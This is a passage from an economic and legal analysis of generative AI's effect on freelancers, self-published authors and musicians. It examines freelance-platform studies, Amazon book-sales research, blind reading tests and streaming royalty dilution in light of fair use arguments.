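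Reinstatement has historically been large but slow. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Job titles added during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8% of labour in 1990. Those added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, which was 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. A freelancer who loses her clients this year can't wait that long, and the new jobs may require skills she doesn't have.

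### One product illustration

Suppose a garden-tool company pays an illustrator $300 for each picture in its catalogue and orders ten a year (all figures here are invented). Of each fee, $200 pays for the drawing itself and $100 for discussing the brief and checking that the tool looks right. A generator can now do the drawing for $20, but the company still wants the illustrator to do the rest.

| Situation | Cost per picture | Illustrator's share | Orders she needs to earn $3,000 |
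|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generator | $300 | $300 | 10 |
| Generator does the drawing | $120 | $100 | 30 |
| Generator also creates $50 of correction work | $170 | $150 | 20 |

The second row shows displacement. The productivity effect depends on how many more pictures the company orders at the lower price. If it orders 15, the illustrator earns $1,500, half her former income. The third row adds reinstatement, since somebody has to check the generated pictures and redraw errors such as a spade with two handles. But if an employee in the marketing department does this work, the illustrator earns nothing, no matter how many pictures the company makes.

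She could instead use the generator herself. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. She gains if she can still charge the old price per assignment, but the platforms have far more workers than jobs, so competition may pass much of the saving to clients. If she charges by the hour, she needs 67% more assignments to fill the same hours.

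### The first freelance studies

Economists could measure displacement early on freelance websites, because clients there hire for short jobs and can stop at any time. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an exposed group, such as writers, changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then subtract the change in a less exposed group over the same period. This removes the effect of any slump that hit both groups equally.

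*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. It made the same comparison for freelancers in design, image editing and art, starting from April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2.

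*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counts advertised jobs instead of following workers. Its data come from another leading freelance site, which the paper doesn't name. The 2024 draft covers about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. It uses data entry, audio and video work as the comparison group for writing, software and engineering jobs, and separately for graphic design and 3D modelling.

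| What the researchers measured | Writing | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts (Demirci and colleagues) | Down 30% | Down 17% |
| Jobs per freelancer each month (Hui and colleagues) | Down 2% | Down 2.1% |
| Earnings per freelancer each month (Hui and colleagues) | Down 5.2% | Down 5.2% |

The gap between a 30% fall and a 2% fall is smaller than it looks. The 30% figure counts job posts, and as few as a quarter of the posts on the site that Demirci and colleagues studied led to a hire. Hui and colleagues' 2% figure comes from a mathematical transformation of job counts that can handle zeros, but its results are hard to read as percentages when many freelancers have no jobs in a typical month. They also report that a writer's chance of winning any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that those who did find work won 4.7% fewer jobs, which together suggest a fall of roughly 14%.

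The fall in writing posts is fairly convincing, since writing also shrank from 10% to 7.9% of all posts in the sample. The evidence for images is weaker. After the image generators arrived, graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% to 30.2% of posts, while the comparison jobs rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, so the ratio between them barely changed. The 17% estimate uses the logarithm of weekly posts in each country, which can give a small market as much influence as a large one. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which concerns freelancers in Kenya, contrasts the losses that Hui and colleagues found with other early research that estimated less disruption in image work.

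Demirci and colleagues left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which translators' earnings fell but their prices didn't change significantly. These translators apparently earned less because they had less work.

Teutloff and colleagues found in 2025 that demand for writing and translation had fallen, most sharply for short jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that demand for some other skills increased.

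The loss of short jobs may help explain why Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and software jobs offered higher pay. Suppose clients advertise 100 short jobs at $50 each and 100 longer ones at $150 each, and then 60 of the short jobs disappear. Average pay rises from $100 to about $121 even though no job pays more than before, and total pay falls from $20,000 to $17,000.

### The evidence from 2026

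The early studies ended within months of ChatGPT's release, so the losses they found could have been temporary. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each type of work by how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in translation, the most exposed category, won about 7% fewer contracts relative to those in a category with no exposure. In the final year the gap was 9.6%. These percentages come from a transformed count, and more than half of the quarterly observations are zero, so the finding that the gap grew is probably more reliable than its exact size.

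Siddiq and Zhang's exposure score leaves out image and music generators. It rates photography at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats music production as unexposed. Some freelancers in the comparison group may therefore also have lost work to AI. If they did, the study understates the damage. The study also can't show what happened to illustrators.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) looks at clients instead, using payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Among businesses that paid for freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, the share of spending that went to those sites fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses had stopped using the freelance sites.

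Part of this fall would have happened without AI. Stevens selected businesses that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and some of them would have finished their projects and stopped. He therefore compared businesses that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had used them less. For each dollar the most reliant group stopped spending on the sites, it spent only 3 cents more on AI. The next group spent 30 cents more.

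These figures give opposite results under the condition for labour demand. If people do half of all tasks, a machine that costs 3% as much as a person would increase total demand for labour, while one that costs 30% as much would reduce it. But replacing a dollar's worth of freelance work probably costs more than 3 cents. Stevens notes that his data omit other costs, such as engineers to build and maintain the AI systems. Some businesses may also have given the work to their own staff.

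*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures by type of work. OpenAI and Upwork staff wrote the report, and both companies have an interest in its findings. It compares ChatGPT conversations with Upwork job posts. Content writing accounted for 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of the posts. Over two years, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts in general.

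| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% |

Content writing's share of posts fell by almost a third in a year, art and illustration's by about a ninth, and graphic design's hardly at all. This suggests that clients were cutting back on writers much faster than on designers. But these are shares of a changing total, so they don't show how many posts disappeared.

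Chin and colleagues conclude that simple substitution explains only part of the pattern. Substitution would lower the Upwork share of work that people often do with ChatGPT and raise the share of work they seldom do with it, and the change fit this pattern in 43 of 63 categories. They also found that fixed-price jobs involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than comparable jobs without it. That is some evidence of reinstatement, though a budget is an offer rather than a payment, and the people who get these jobs may not be the writers who lost theirs.

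### Whether experience protected anyone

Hui and colleagues tested whether good freelancers suffered less than others, using past earnings, past jobs, success rates, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these protected writers or image-makers, and the best freelancers may even have lost more than the rest. One possible reason is that generators help weaker freelancers more. Another is that the best ones charged more and didn't cut their prices much when a cheap alternative appeared. These results contrast with Judge Chhabria's expectation that famous authors would suffer least.

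Siddiq and Zhang found a similar pattern in newer data. They split freelancers into two groups by how much demand their experience, credentials and reputation had attracted before ChatGPT. The higher-demand group's advantage shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the final year. In that year, clients in exposed fields also moved towards cheaper freelancers. If clients think a beginner with ChatGPT will deliver much the same text as a veteran, the veteran's good reviews are worth less.

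In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, the Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany (2026) is more hopeful about expertise. He argues that freelancers with complex skills can use AI to increase their value, while those who sell standard services struggle. Both accounts can be right, because experience helps only if clients still want freelancers to do the kind of work they gained it in. Ten years of writing product descriptions offers little protection when AI can write them, but an illustrator who can also plan an advertising campaign has another service to sell.

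### Workers and commissions that the data miss

None of these studies shows how many people left the profession. Hui and colleagues, like Siddiq and Zhang, collected profiles after ChatGPT's release, so freelancers who had already closed their accounts don't appear. Suppose 100 translators each have ten contracts a year, demand falls by a fifth, and 20 close their accounts. The remaining 80 still have ten contracts each, so a researcher who sees only those 80 would find no loss. Siddiq and Zhang also included only people who had won a contract in 2022, which excludes anyone who tried to start a career after ChatGPT appeared.

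Other freelancers stayed on the platform but changed what they did. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, describes research in which established freelancers submitted 51–62% fewer bids after ChatGPT's release, although total earnings and contracts on the platform remained steady. Copywriters and translators were among those most likely to move into entirely new kinds of work. A translator who now does bookkeeping may earn as much as before, even though her field has lost a worker. If she moved to a job outside the platform, the researchers can't see whether her income rose or fell.

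Much commissioned work never appears on freelance job platforms. Publishers email illustrators they already know, agencies send documents to their regular translators, and companies employ copywriters. If a publisher generates a book cover instead of emailing its usual illustrator, no job post disappears. Platform data also cannot distinguish a generated picture that replaced a $300 commission from one that took no work from anyone, such as a picture made by a café owner who would never have paid an artist.

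Surveys could reach some of these people, but the results may be biased. A professional association usually surveys its own members, who may be more established than the average freelancer and may not include people who have left the profession. Members who have lost work also have more reason to reply, and respondents have to guess why a client stopped hiring them.

Even a perfect count of lost commissions would only compare the current market with one that has no generators. A generator trained only on permitted text might have taken most of the same work, particularly routine jobs such as product descriptions. None of these studies estimates how much it would have taken.

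## Evidence from the book market

Lost book sales are easier to trace than lost commissions because every title on Amazon has its own sales record. Two teams have used Amazon data to study how publishing changed after language models became able to write at length. One concludes that human authors now earn less per book, and the other that readers have gained a little and established authors are publishing more.

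### Sales of 14,419 novels

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (July 2026), is the most direct attempt yet to measure dilution. The researchers took self-published genre fiction that appeared on Amazon as e-books between January 2023 and March 2026, removed titles with almost no sales, and sampled the rest at random. They bought the books, borrowed them from libraries or asked their writers for copies. They ran the full text of all 14,419 books through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales data up to 29 June 2026.

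The researchers first compared the books' launch windows, meaning any pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("AI-heavy") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

An AI-heavy book earned about half as much, on average, as a book with no detected AI text. But these figures pool launches from more than three years, and the AI-heavy share rose throughout. AI-heavy books accounted for almost none of the copies sold by sampled books each quarter in early 2023, and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. By then they made up 31% of the sampled books newly entering the top 25 in their genre.

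Some of these books sold very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 in a year on 80,431 copies, and one pen name took $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's commission. This fits poorly with the researchers' emphasis on volume over quality, because eight novels averaging more than $200,000 each look more like a run of hits than a flood. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes Bill Johns, who is closer to the popular image. He has 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy, and tries to add ten a week. Both kinds of publisher can take readers from the Regency novelist, though Johns would need a great many books to take as many readers as one hit does.

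### How much of the growth was built in

In the study's most quoted result, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, misreads this as a fall in revenue "per book sold". Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so revenue per copy rose by about a fifth.

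These multiples are poor evidence of dilution because the sample contains no books released before January 2023. The total for the first quarter of 2023 therefore covers one quarter of releases, while the total for early 2026 covers thirteen. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total would have grown 13-fold even without AI. It grew 38.3-fold, so quarterly releases averaged about three times their starting level, which is still a large increase but much smaller than 38.3-fold.

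Revenue per title has the same problem, since books tend to sell best when they are new. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one.

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Titles selling | 100 | 1,300 |
| Total revenue | $10,000 | $34,000 |
| Revenue per title | $100 | $26 |

Titles grow 13-fold and revenue grows 3.4-fold, so average revenue per title falls by about three-quarters, even though nobody has used AI and no author is worse off than before. A court should give the figures of 19.2 and 8.9 very little weight.

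### Comparing equal launch windows

In a stronger test, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* compares the launch-window revenue of books released in 2023 and 2025, so that every book has had the same time to sell. Among books with no detected AI text, average revenue fell in seven of eight genre groups and rose by 35% in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror.

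This comparison answers the most obvious objection, that thousands of weak AI titles had dragged the average down, because it excludes those titles. The exception, fantasy and horror, also supports the dilution theory. AI text reached this group later and to a lesser extent than any other, so the theory would predict the smallest loss there.

The results for 2024 are harder to explain. Revenue per book rose that year for books with and without AI text, then fell in 2025 to below its 2023 level. AI-written books were spreading quickly in 2024, so if dilution was already lowering revenue, something else must have outweighed it, such as a change in readers' tastes or in how Amazon promoted books. Whatever raised revenue in 2024 could also have faded in 2025 and caused part of the fall. The researchers reply that a trend across the whole market would have lowered revenue for fantasy too. That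 is a fair point, but it rests on one genre group, which may have had its own boom.

The books with no AI text in 2025 also had different authors from those in 2023. Suppose nine novelists earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $10,000, for an average of $1,900. If the tenth starts writing with AI, her books leave the group and its average drops to $1,000, although no author earns less. A study that followed the same human authors from year to year would avoid this problem.

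The researchers also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Part of that drop would occur even if readers chose at random, because when more of the available books contain AI text, fewer top places go to the rest.

The researchers accept that their comparisons are associational. Genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and AI books were not randomly assigned to genres. The equal-window result is still decent evidence that human authors' returns fell in most of this market. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, and it doesn't reliably measure how much of the fall AI caused.

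### The detector, the publisher's data and Kindle Unlimited

Pangram's published error rates are low, at 0.04% for human text wrongly flagged and 0.14% for AI text missed. But the program divides a book into many passages, and one flagged passage is enough to take the book out of the "no AI text" group. If a novel had 200 passages, each with an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 8% of entirely human novels would end up in the group with a little AI text. Almost none would reach 25% through such errors, so the AI-heavy group is more reliable than the division between books with no AI text and books with some. The basic pattern also holds at a stricter cutoff, since books with more than 50% AI text made up 15.0% of titles but only 7.9% of sales.

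Missed AI text may be a bigger problem. In an earlier experiment, Pangram caught only 3% of passages from models fine-tuned on a single author's work. The Amazon study used a newer version that is meant to be better at catching disguised text, but some books in the "no AI text" group may still be AI-written. Pangram also can't show how an author worked. The researchers counted every passage that it didn't label "Human Written", which could include a novelist's own draft that a chatbot had heavily edited.

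The sales data came from a large publisher under an agreement that forbids releasing them. Publishers have a stake in the findings because their trade association supports the authors suing OpenAI. That is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but an expert hired by OpenAI would want to examine them.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets readers borrow books for a monthly fee. In genres with more titles on the service, the lead of books with no AI text over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller in sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue. This would be expected if authors are sharing a fixed pool of money. But the comparison involves only a handful of genre groups, and the sales data don't separate borrowed copies from bought ones. The researchers calculated revenue by multiplying copies by the listed price, so any borrowed copies in the count would make their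 revenue figures too high.

The researchers also could not see Amazon's search results or recommendations. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book "might not even show" among related titles because so many AI-written ones match the same search terms. The Copyright Office has also raised the worry that human-written books will become harder to find. This is plausible, but the study has no direct evidence for it.

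### A wider survey with a different result

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimate that Amazon releases of e-books of all kinds rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books grew most, about ninefold from peak month to peak month, while romance roughly tripled. Sports, self-help and computing also grew quickly, which fits Judge Chhabria's guess that practical guides would be among the more exposed books.

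The two economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through Pangram. AI text was nearly absent before 2023, appeared in 30% of new books that year, and passed 60% during 2025. This share is far higher than in the genre-fiction sample, partly because the economists' sample included nonfiction and titles that hardly sell.

AI books received 61% fewer reader ratings than human books from the same category and month. The study used the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales. Most of the gap came from differences in who used AI, since newcomers and authors with weaker records were much more likely to use it. Among books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The overall gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

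The two studies agree fairly well up to this point, but they disagree about human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of these books and the typical number of ratings they received stayed about the same after ChatGPT's release. Authors who had published before the release put out more books from 2024 on. In the current version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output without AI has been stable.

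The studies may disagree partly because they use different kinds of average. Suppose that 99 books earn $100 each and a bestseller earns $10,000. If the bestseller's revenue halves, average revenue falls by a quarter, but the typical book still earns $100. The Amazon study used ordinary averages, which depend heavily on bestsellers, while Reimers and Waldfogel averaged logarithms, which better reflect the typical book. Reimers and Waldfogel also had to estimate how many ratings a book from 2025 would have after six years, using growth over two months in early 2026. Human authors may also have done worse in genre fiction but not across all books.

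The steady output is the best evidence against Judge Chhabria's fear that writers will give up, but authors who earn less don't always write less. A novelist who earns less from each book may publish more of them to pay the same bills. Holloway's *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books* mentions the self-published author Jess Michaels, who told *The New York Times* that her sales had dropped steeply as ChatGPT improved. One author's sales can fall for many reasons, but her experience shows why release counts can't be used to measure income.

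### How readers can gain while authors lose

A reader with more books to choose from may find one she likes better, and some of the money she spends on it would otherwise have gone to another author. Reimers and Waldfogel used a standard model of demand to estimate the benefit to readers, comparing the value of all e-books released in a year with the value of those with no detected AI text. Books with detected AI text added 0.44% to that value in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025.

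Their model also implies something about human authors' sales. When new books are a small part of everything people might buy, adding AI books multiplies

- readers' benefit by (1 − *x*)<sup>−(1−*σ*)</sup>
- sales of human books by (1 − *x*)<sup>*σ*</sup>

where *x* is the AI books' share of all sales. The number *σ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily readers swap one book for another instead of buying an extra one. The results for 2025 imply that *x* was about 12%. Reimers and Waldfogel calculated the readers' gains below for three values of *σ*. The losses follow from the formula and are not their own estimates.

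| *σ* | Readers' gain in 2025 | Implied change in sales of human books |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | −3% |
| 0.443 (main estimate) | 7.2% | −5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | −9% |

On the main estimate, for every 100 copies that AI books sold, about 43 replaced a human book and 57 were extra sales. If readers see books as close substitutes, authors lose more and readers gain less. Regency romances may be closer substitutes for each other than travel guides and memoirs are, which would put them nearer the bottom row, so romance novelists could lose more than the average. The main value of *σ* comes from the economists' earlier research on books, and nobody has measured how readily readers swap human romances for generated ones.

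In this model an extra book can never make readers worse off, so only the size of their gain is informative. The model leaves out the time readers spend sorting through bad books. It also covers only new releases, so a gain of 7% of the value of a year's new e-books is a much smaller share of the value of all books. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) makes the gain conditional on readers being able to ignore the bad books easily. The blogger reads many mysteries of middling quality and suspects that AI could have improved some of them.

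The estimate has also shrunk. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that circulates the paper, gives a later figure of roughly 5%, or 10% at the peak rate of new releases. Readers would have lost 13% if average quality had fallen as it did but the number of books had stayed the same, so they gained only because there were so many more books. The paper's current abstract describes the gain as modest and gives no number.

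The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copied work, so the readers' gain would matter more to a legislature choosing a remedy than to a court deciding fair use.

### Blind reading tests

Sales depend on price, reputation and Amazon's rankings as well as on the writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the writing by itself. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs, most of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. The writers wrote passages of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

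The trained readers strongly preferred human writing to that of models given only instructions and examples, but on quality they chose fine-tuned ChatGPT over the human writers by 58% to 42%. General readers leaned towards the AI on quality even before fine-tuning, choosing it 50–62% of the time depending on the model. After fine-tuning, they preferred it by 70% to 30%.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only instructions, but preferred AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. The 131 general readers preferred AI writing throughout. The experiment again involved 28 expert writers, 50 celebrated authors and three models, so it provides little independent confirmation. The interviews are more informative. Several writers said they no longer trusted their ability to recognise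 good human prose. In their written explanations, general readers stressed clarity and flow more than narrative voice.

These results are limited evidence about book sales. The human passages were also imitations, so readers never chose between an AI passage and one by Atwood herself. General readers also agreed little about quality, which suggests that the 70% reflects varied tastes more than a shared judgment that the AI passage was better. A larger quiz by *The New York Times*, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found a smaller preference for AI, 54% among more than 86,000 readers.

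Readers in these tests judged 450-word passages, roughly what a shopper sees in a free preview. They could assess the sentences, but not whether the plot holds together or whether they would finish the book or tell a friend about it. Their preferences are therefore more relevant to whether someone tries an unknown author than to whether she buys the author's next book. If 70% of readers preferred a generated opening to the Regency novelist's, that would not mean 70% of her customers will leave. On Amazon, AI-heavy novels earned about half as much per title as books with no AI text, even though none of the books in that study disclosed whether they contained AI text.

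Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fame may protect authors less than Judge Chhabria expected, since a model can imitate a distinctive voice. But readers who want an Agatha Christie novel look for her name, and the experiment removed all names, as well as the labels that would identify machine-written passages. The cost comparison is more worrying for authors without a following. The 28 writers would have charged about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, compared with a median of $81 for a fine-tuned model's raw text. Turning that text into a coherent novel would cost more, but even with hundreds of hours of editing, the total could be less than $25,000. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and today's are much better at long texts.

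### What the evidence offers a plaintiff like those in Kadrey

Judge Chhabria wanted to know whether the defendant's own model could write competing books. Neither sales study identifies which model wrote which novel. But Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey of 1,229 mostly self-published authors, in which 45% used AI in their work and 85% of those used ChatGPT, although some may use it only for research or marketing. The reading experiment also shows that a fine-tuned OpenAI model could write passages that readers liked. This evidence would help the novelists suing OpenAI, but it would have done little for the plaintiffs in Kadrey, who were suing Meta.

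The evidence that AI books compete with human ones is strongest for self-published genre fiction, where both appear in the same rankings and readers often can't tell them apart. The Regency novelist could rely on this evidence if she self-publishes, but a memoirist with a traditional publisher could not. Even for the novelist, the evidence leaves a legal gap. The fourth factor concerns the market for works that a developer copied, but every book in the Amazon sample came out in 2023 or later, and many were probably too recent to be in the training data of the models that wrote their competitors. The losses in the study may therefore have fallen largely on authors whose books no developer had copied.

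A plaintiff can now cite the fall in launch revenue in seven of eight genre groups as evidence of lost sales, and a defendant can reply that human output and ratings were stable in the wider survey. Judge Chhabria also asked whether the effect was likely to grow. Both studies suggest that it is, since AI books' share of sales has risen and their disadvantage has narrowed. An author would still have to link these averages to her own sales, perhaps by comparing her books with similar ones in genres that have few AI titles.

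The evidence is thinnest on whether authors would have lost less if developers had not copied their books. The Amazon researchers did look for traces of existing books in the bestsellers. They measured how much of the text consisted of phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels and 37.7% in the 50 top-earning novels with no AI text. In a separate group of prize-winning and prize-nominated literary fiction, they made up 19.1%.

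Krass takes this to mean that there was a lot of copying, but the researchers say their measure can't establish copying from any particular book. One phrase they found, "The question circled his mind like a vulture", is one that two writers could easily invent independently. The high figure for human bestsellers suggests that popular fiction shares much of its language anyway. At most, the gap of about seven percentage points is weak evidence that the models picked up some of their phrasing from books rather than websites.

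## Evidence from music and images

Music streaming is the clearest case in which one producer's gain is another's loss, because most services pay rights holders from a fixed pool. Streaming is also easier to check than bookselling, because the services record what people play and two have published figures.

### Two percent of a royalty pool

The pool is the part of subscribers' and advertisers' payments that a service doesn't keep. Rights holders share it in proportion to plays, so the payment per play changes from month to month.

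Suppose the royalty pool is $1 million a month and listeners play human songs 100 million times, so each play earns one cent. AI-generated tracks then take 2% of all plays. Listeners might play these tracks instead of human songs or in addition to them.

| | No generated tracks | Played instead of human songs | Played in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays of human songs | 100 million | 98 million | 100 million |
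| Plays of generated tracks | 0 | 2 million | 2.04 million |
| Payment per play | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.98 cents |
| Total for human songs | $1,000,000 | $980,000 | $980,000 |

The owners of human songs lose $20,000 either way. If listeners bought songs one at a time, the owners would lose money only in the first case, because an extra download of a generated song wouldn't reduce anyone else's income. The pool would grow if generated music brought in new subscribers, but a subscriber who leaves it running all night pays the same monthly fee as before.

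A service can also divide each subscriber's money among only the artists that subscriber plays, as SoundCloud began doing for some independent musicians in 2021. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10. Ana plays 50 human songs, and Ben plays generated sleep music 150 times. If the service pools the money and divides it by total plays, as is usual, the generated tracks receive three-quarters of the $20, or $15, which includes half of Ana's money. If it divides each subscriber's money separately, they receive only Ben's $10.

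This method doesn't fully prevent dilution. If every subscriber gave generated tracks 2% of their plays, human musicians would still lose 2%. But a band whose fans never play generated tracks would lose nothing, and a fake account could never take out more than it paid in.

### What the streaming services report

The French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect tracks made entirely by AI since January 2025. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts these tracks at roughly 10% of daily uploads that month and 18% by April. In September, Deezer (2025) reported more than 30,000 such tracks a day, or 28% of uploads. The number had reached about 90,000 a day by June 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

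Apple Music's figures come from Oliver Schusser, the vice-president in charge of the service. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* describes his April 2026 interview.

| | Deezer | Apple Music |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tracks' share of uploads | Over 50% at the June 2026 peak | More than a third |
| Their share of plays | 1–3% | Below 0.5% |
| Share of those plays judged fraudulent | Up to 85% in 2025 | No separate figure |

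Large numbers of uploads have little effect on musicians' income because the pool is paid out according to plays. If someone uploads a million generated songs and nobody plays them, the musicians in the example still earn one cent per play. Deezer now plans to delete generated tracks that go six months without a play.

Comparing uploads with plays makes generated music look somewhat less popular than it is, because every upload is new while many plays go to old songs. If new releases got only 10% of Apple's plays, generated tracks could account for up to 5% of plays of new music, which is still far below their share of uploads.

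The fraudulent plays reduce the effect further, because Deezer removes those it detects before dividing the pool. If generated tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those plays are fake, genuine plays of generated tracks are 0.3% of the total. Deezer judged 8% of all plays fraudulent in 2025, so it would divide the money among the remaining 92%, and generated tracks would receive about 0.33%. For each $1 million in the pool, human musicians would lose about $3,300 instead of $20,000. But 85% is Deezer's upper figure. If only half of the plays were fake, the loss would be nearly $11,000.

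Deezer says generated tracks have had a minimal effect on human artists' royalties and credits much of this to its own policies. It keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so its figures don't show how many people would play them on a service that treated all music alike. Apple's low share is better evidence of demand, because the measures in its May 2026 letter to the music industry mainly targeted fraud and mislabelling. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to 'keep music fair'*, Apple collects information about AI use from distributors but doesn't yet show it to listeners.

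People often don't know that they are listening to generated music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell two generated songs from a human one. A year later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports, 74% of people who stream music thought they had no fully generated tracks in their playlists. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one. Generated songs could still be a tiny share of plays, since one track is only 0.2% of a 500-song playlist, but the finding suggests that they are reaching ordinary listeners on other services.

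*Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) describes the platforms as betting that AI music's current low share of listening may not last. The same survey found that 69% of people think fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, though this measures public worry rather than lost income.

### Fake plays and real competition

A streaming fraudster uploads tracks, has automated accounts play them, and collects the royalties. Music generators help because a hundred million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, while a thousand plays each of 100,000 songs might not. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty this year to a scheme that used hundreds of thousands of generated songs. The Copyright Office cited his case when it warned about diluted royalties.

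Undetected fraud takes money from honest musicians, as in the $20,000 example. Schusser called it a "zero-sum game" in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac. But this fraud isn't market substitution, direct or indirect, because no listener chose the fraudster's song over anyone else's.

The difference between real listeners and automated accounts also matters to the argument about training. A company that wants real listeners benefits if its generator was trained on good songs. A fraudster hardly needs good songs, because automated accounts will play anything. He could use recordings of rain, or a generator trained only on public-domain music. Musicians would therefore lose about as much to fraud even if no developer had copied a song without permission. When the publishers suing Anthropic argue that generated songs dilute their streaming royalties, a judge should ask how many of the plays came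 from people.

Fraud is also easier to remedy than competition. Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated plays in 2025 and returned the royalties to the pool. Ross (2026), in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, puts their value at around $17 million. Apple has also doubled its penalties, to between 10% and 50% of the amount involved. If real listeners had generated those plays, other musicians would have lost the same money, but Apple would have had no reason to return it.

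Generated music accounts for only part of the fake plays on Deezer. Even if it got 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, that would be about 2.6% of all plays, less than a third of the 8% that Deezer judged fraudulent. A service can count only the fraud it detects, so some plays of generated tracks that appear genuine are probably fake too.

### The CISAC forecast

The best-known forecast of lost income is much gloomier than these figures. The consultancy PMP Strategy produced it after being commissioned in 2024 by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports the forecast's main result for music, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, is at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study, and CISAC's members have an interest in showing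 that creators need protection.

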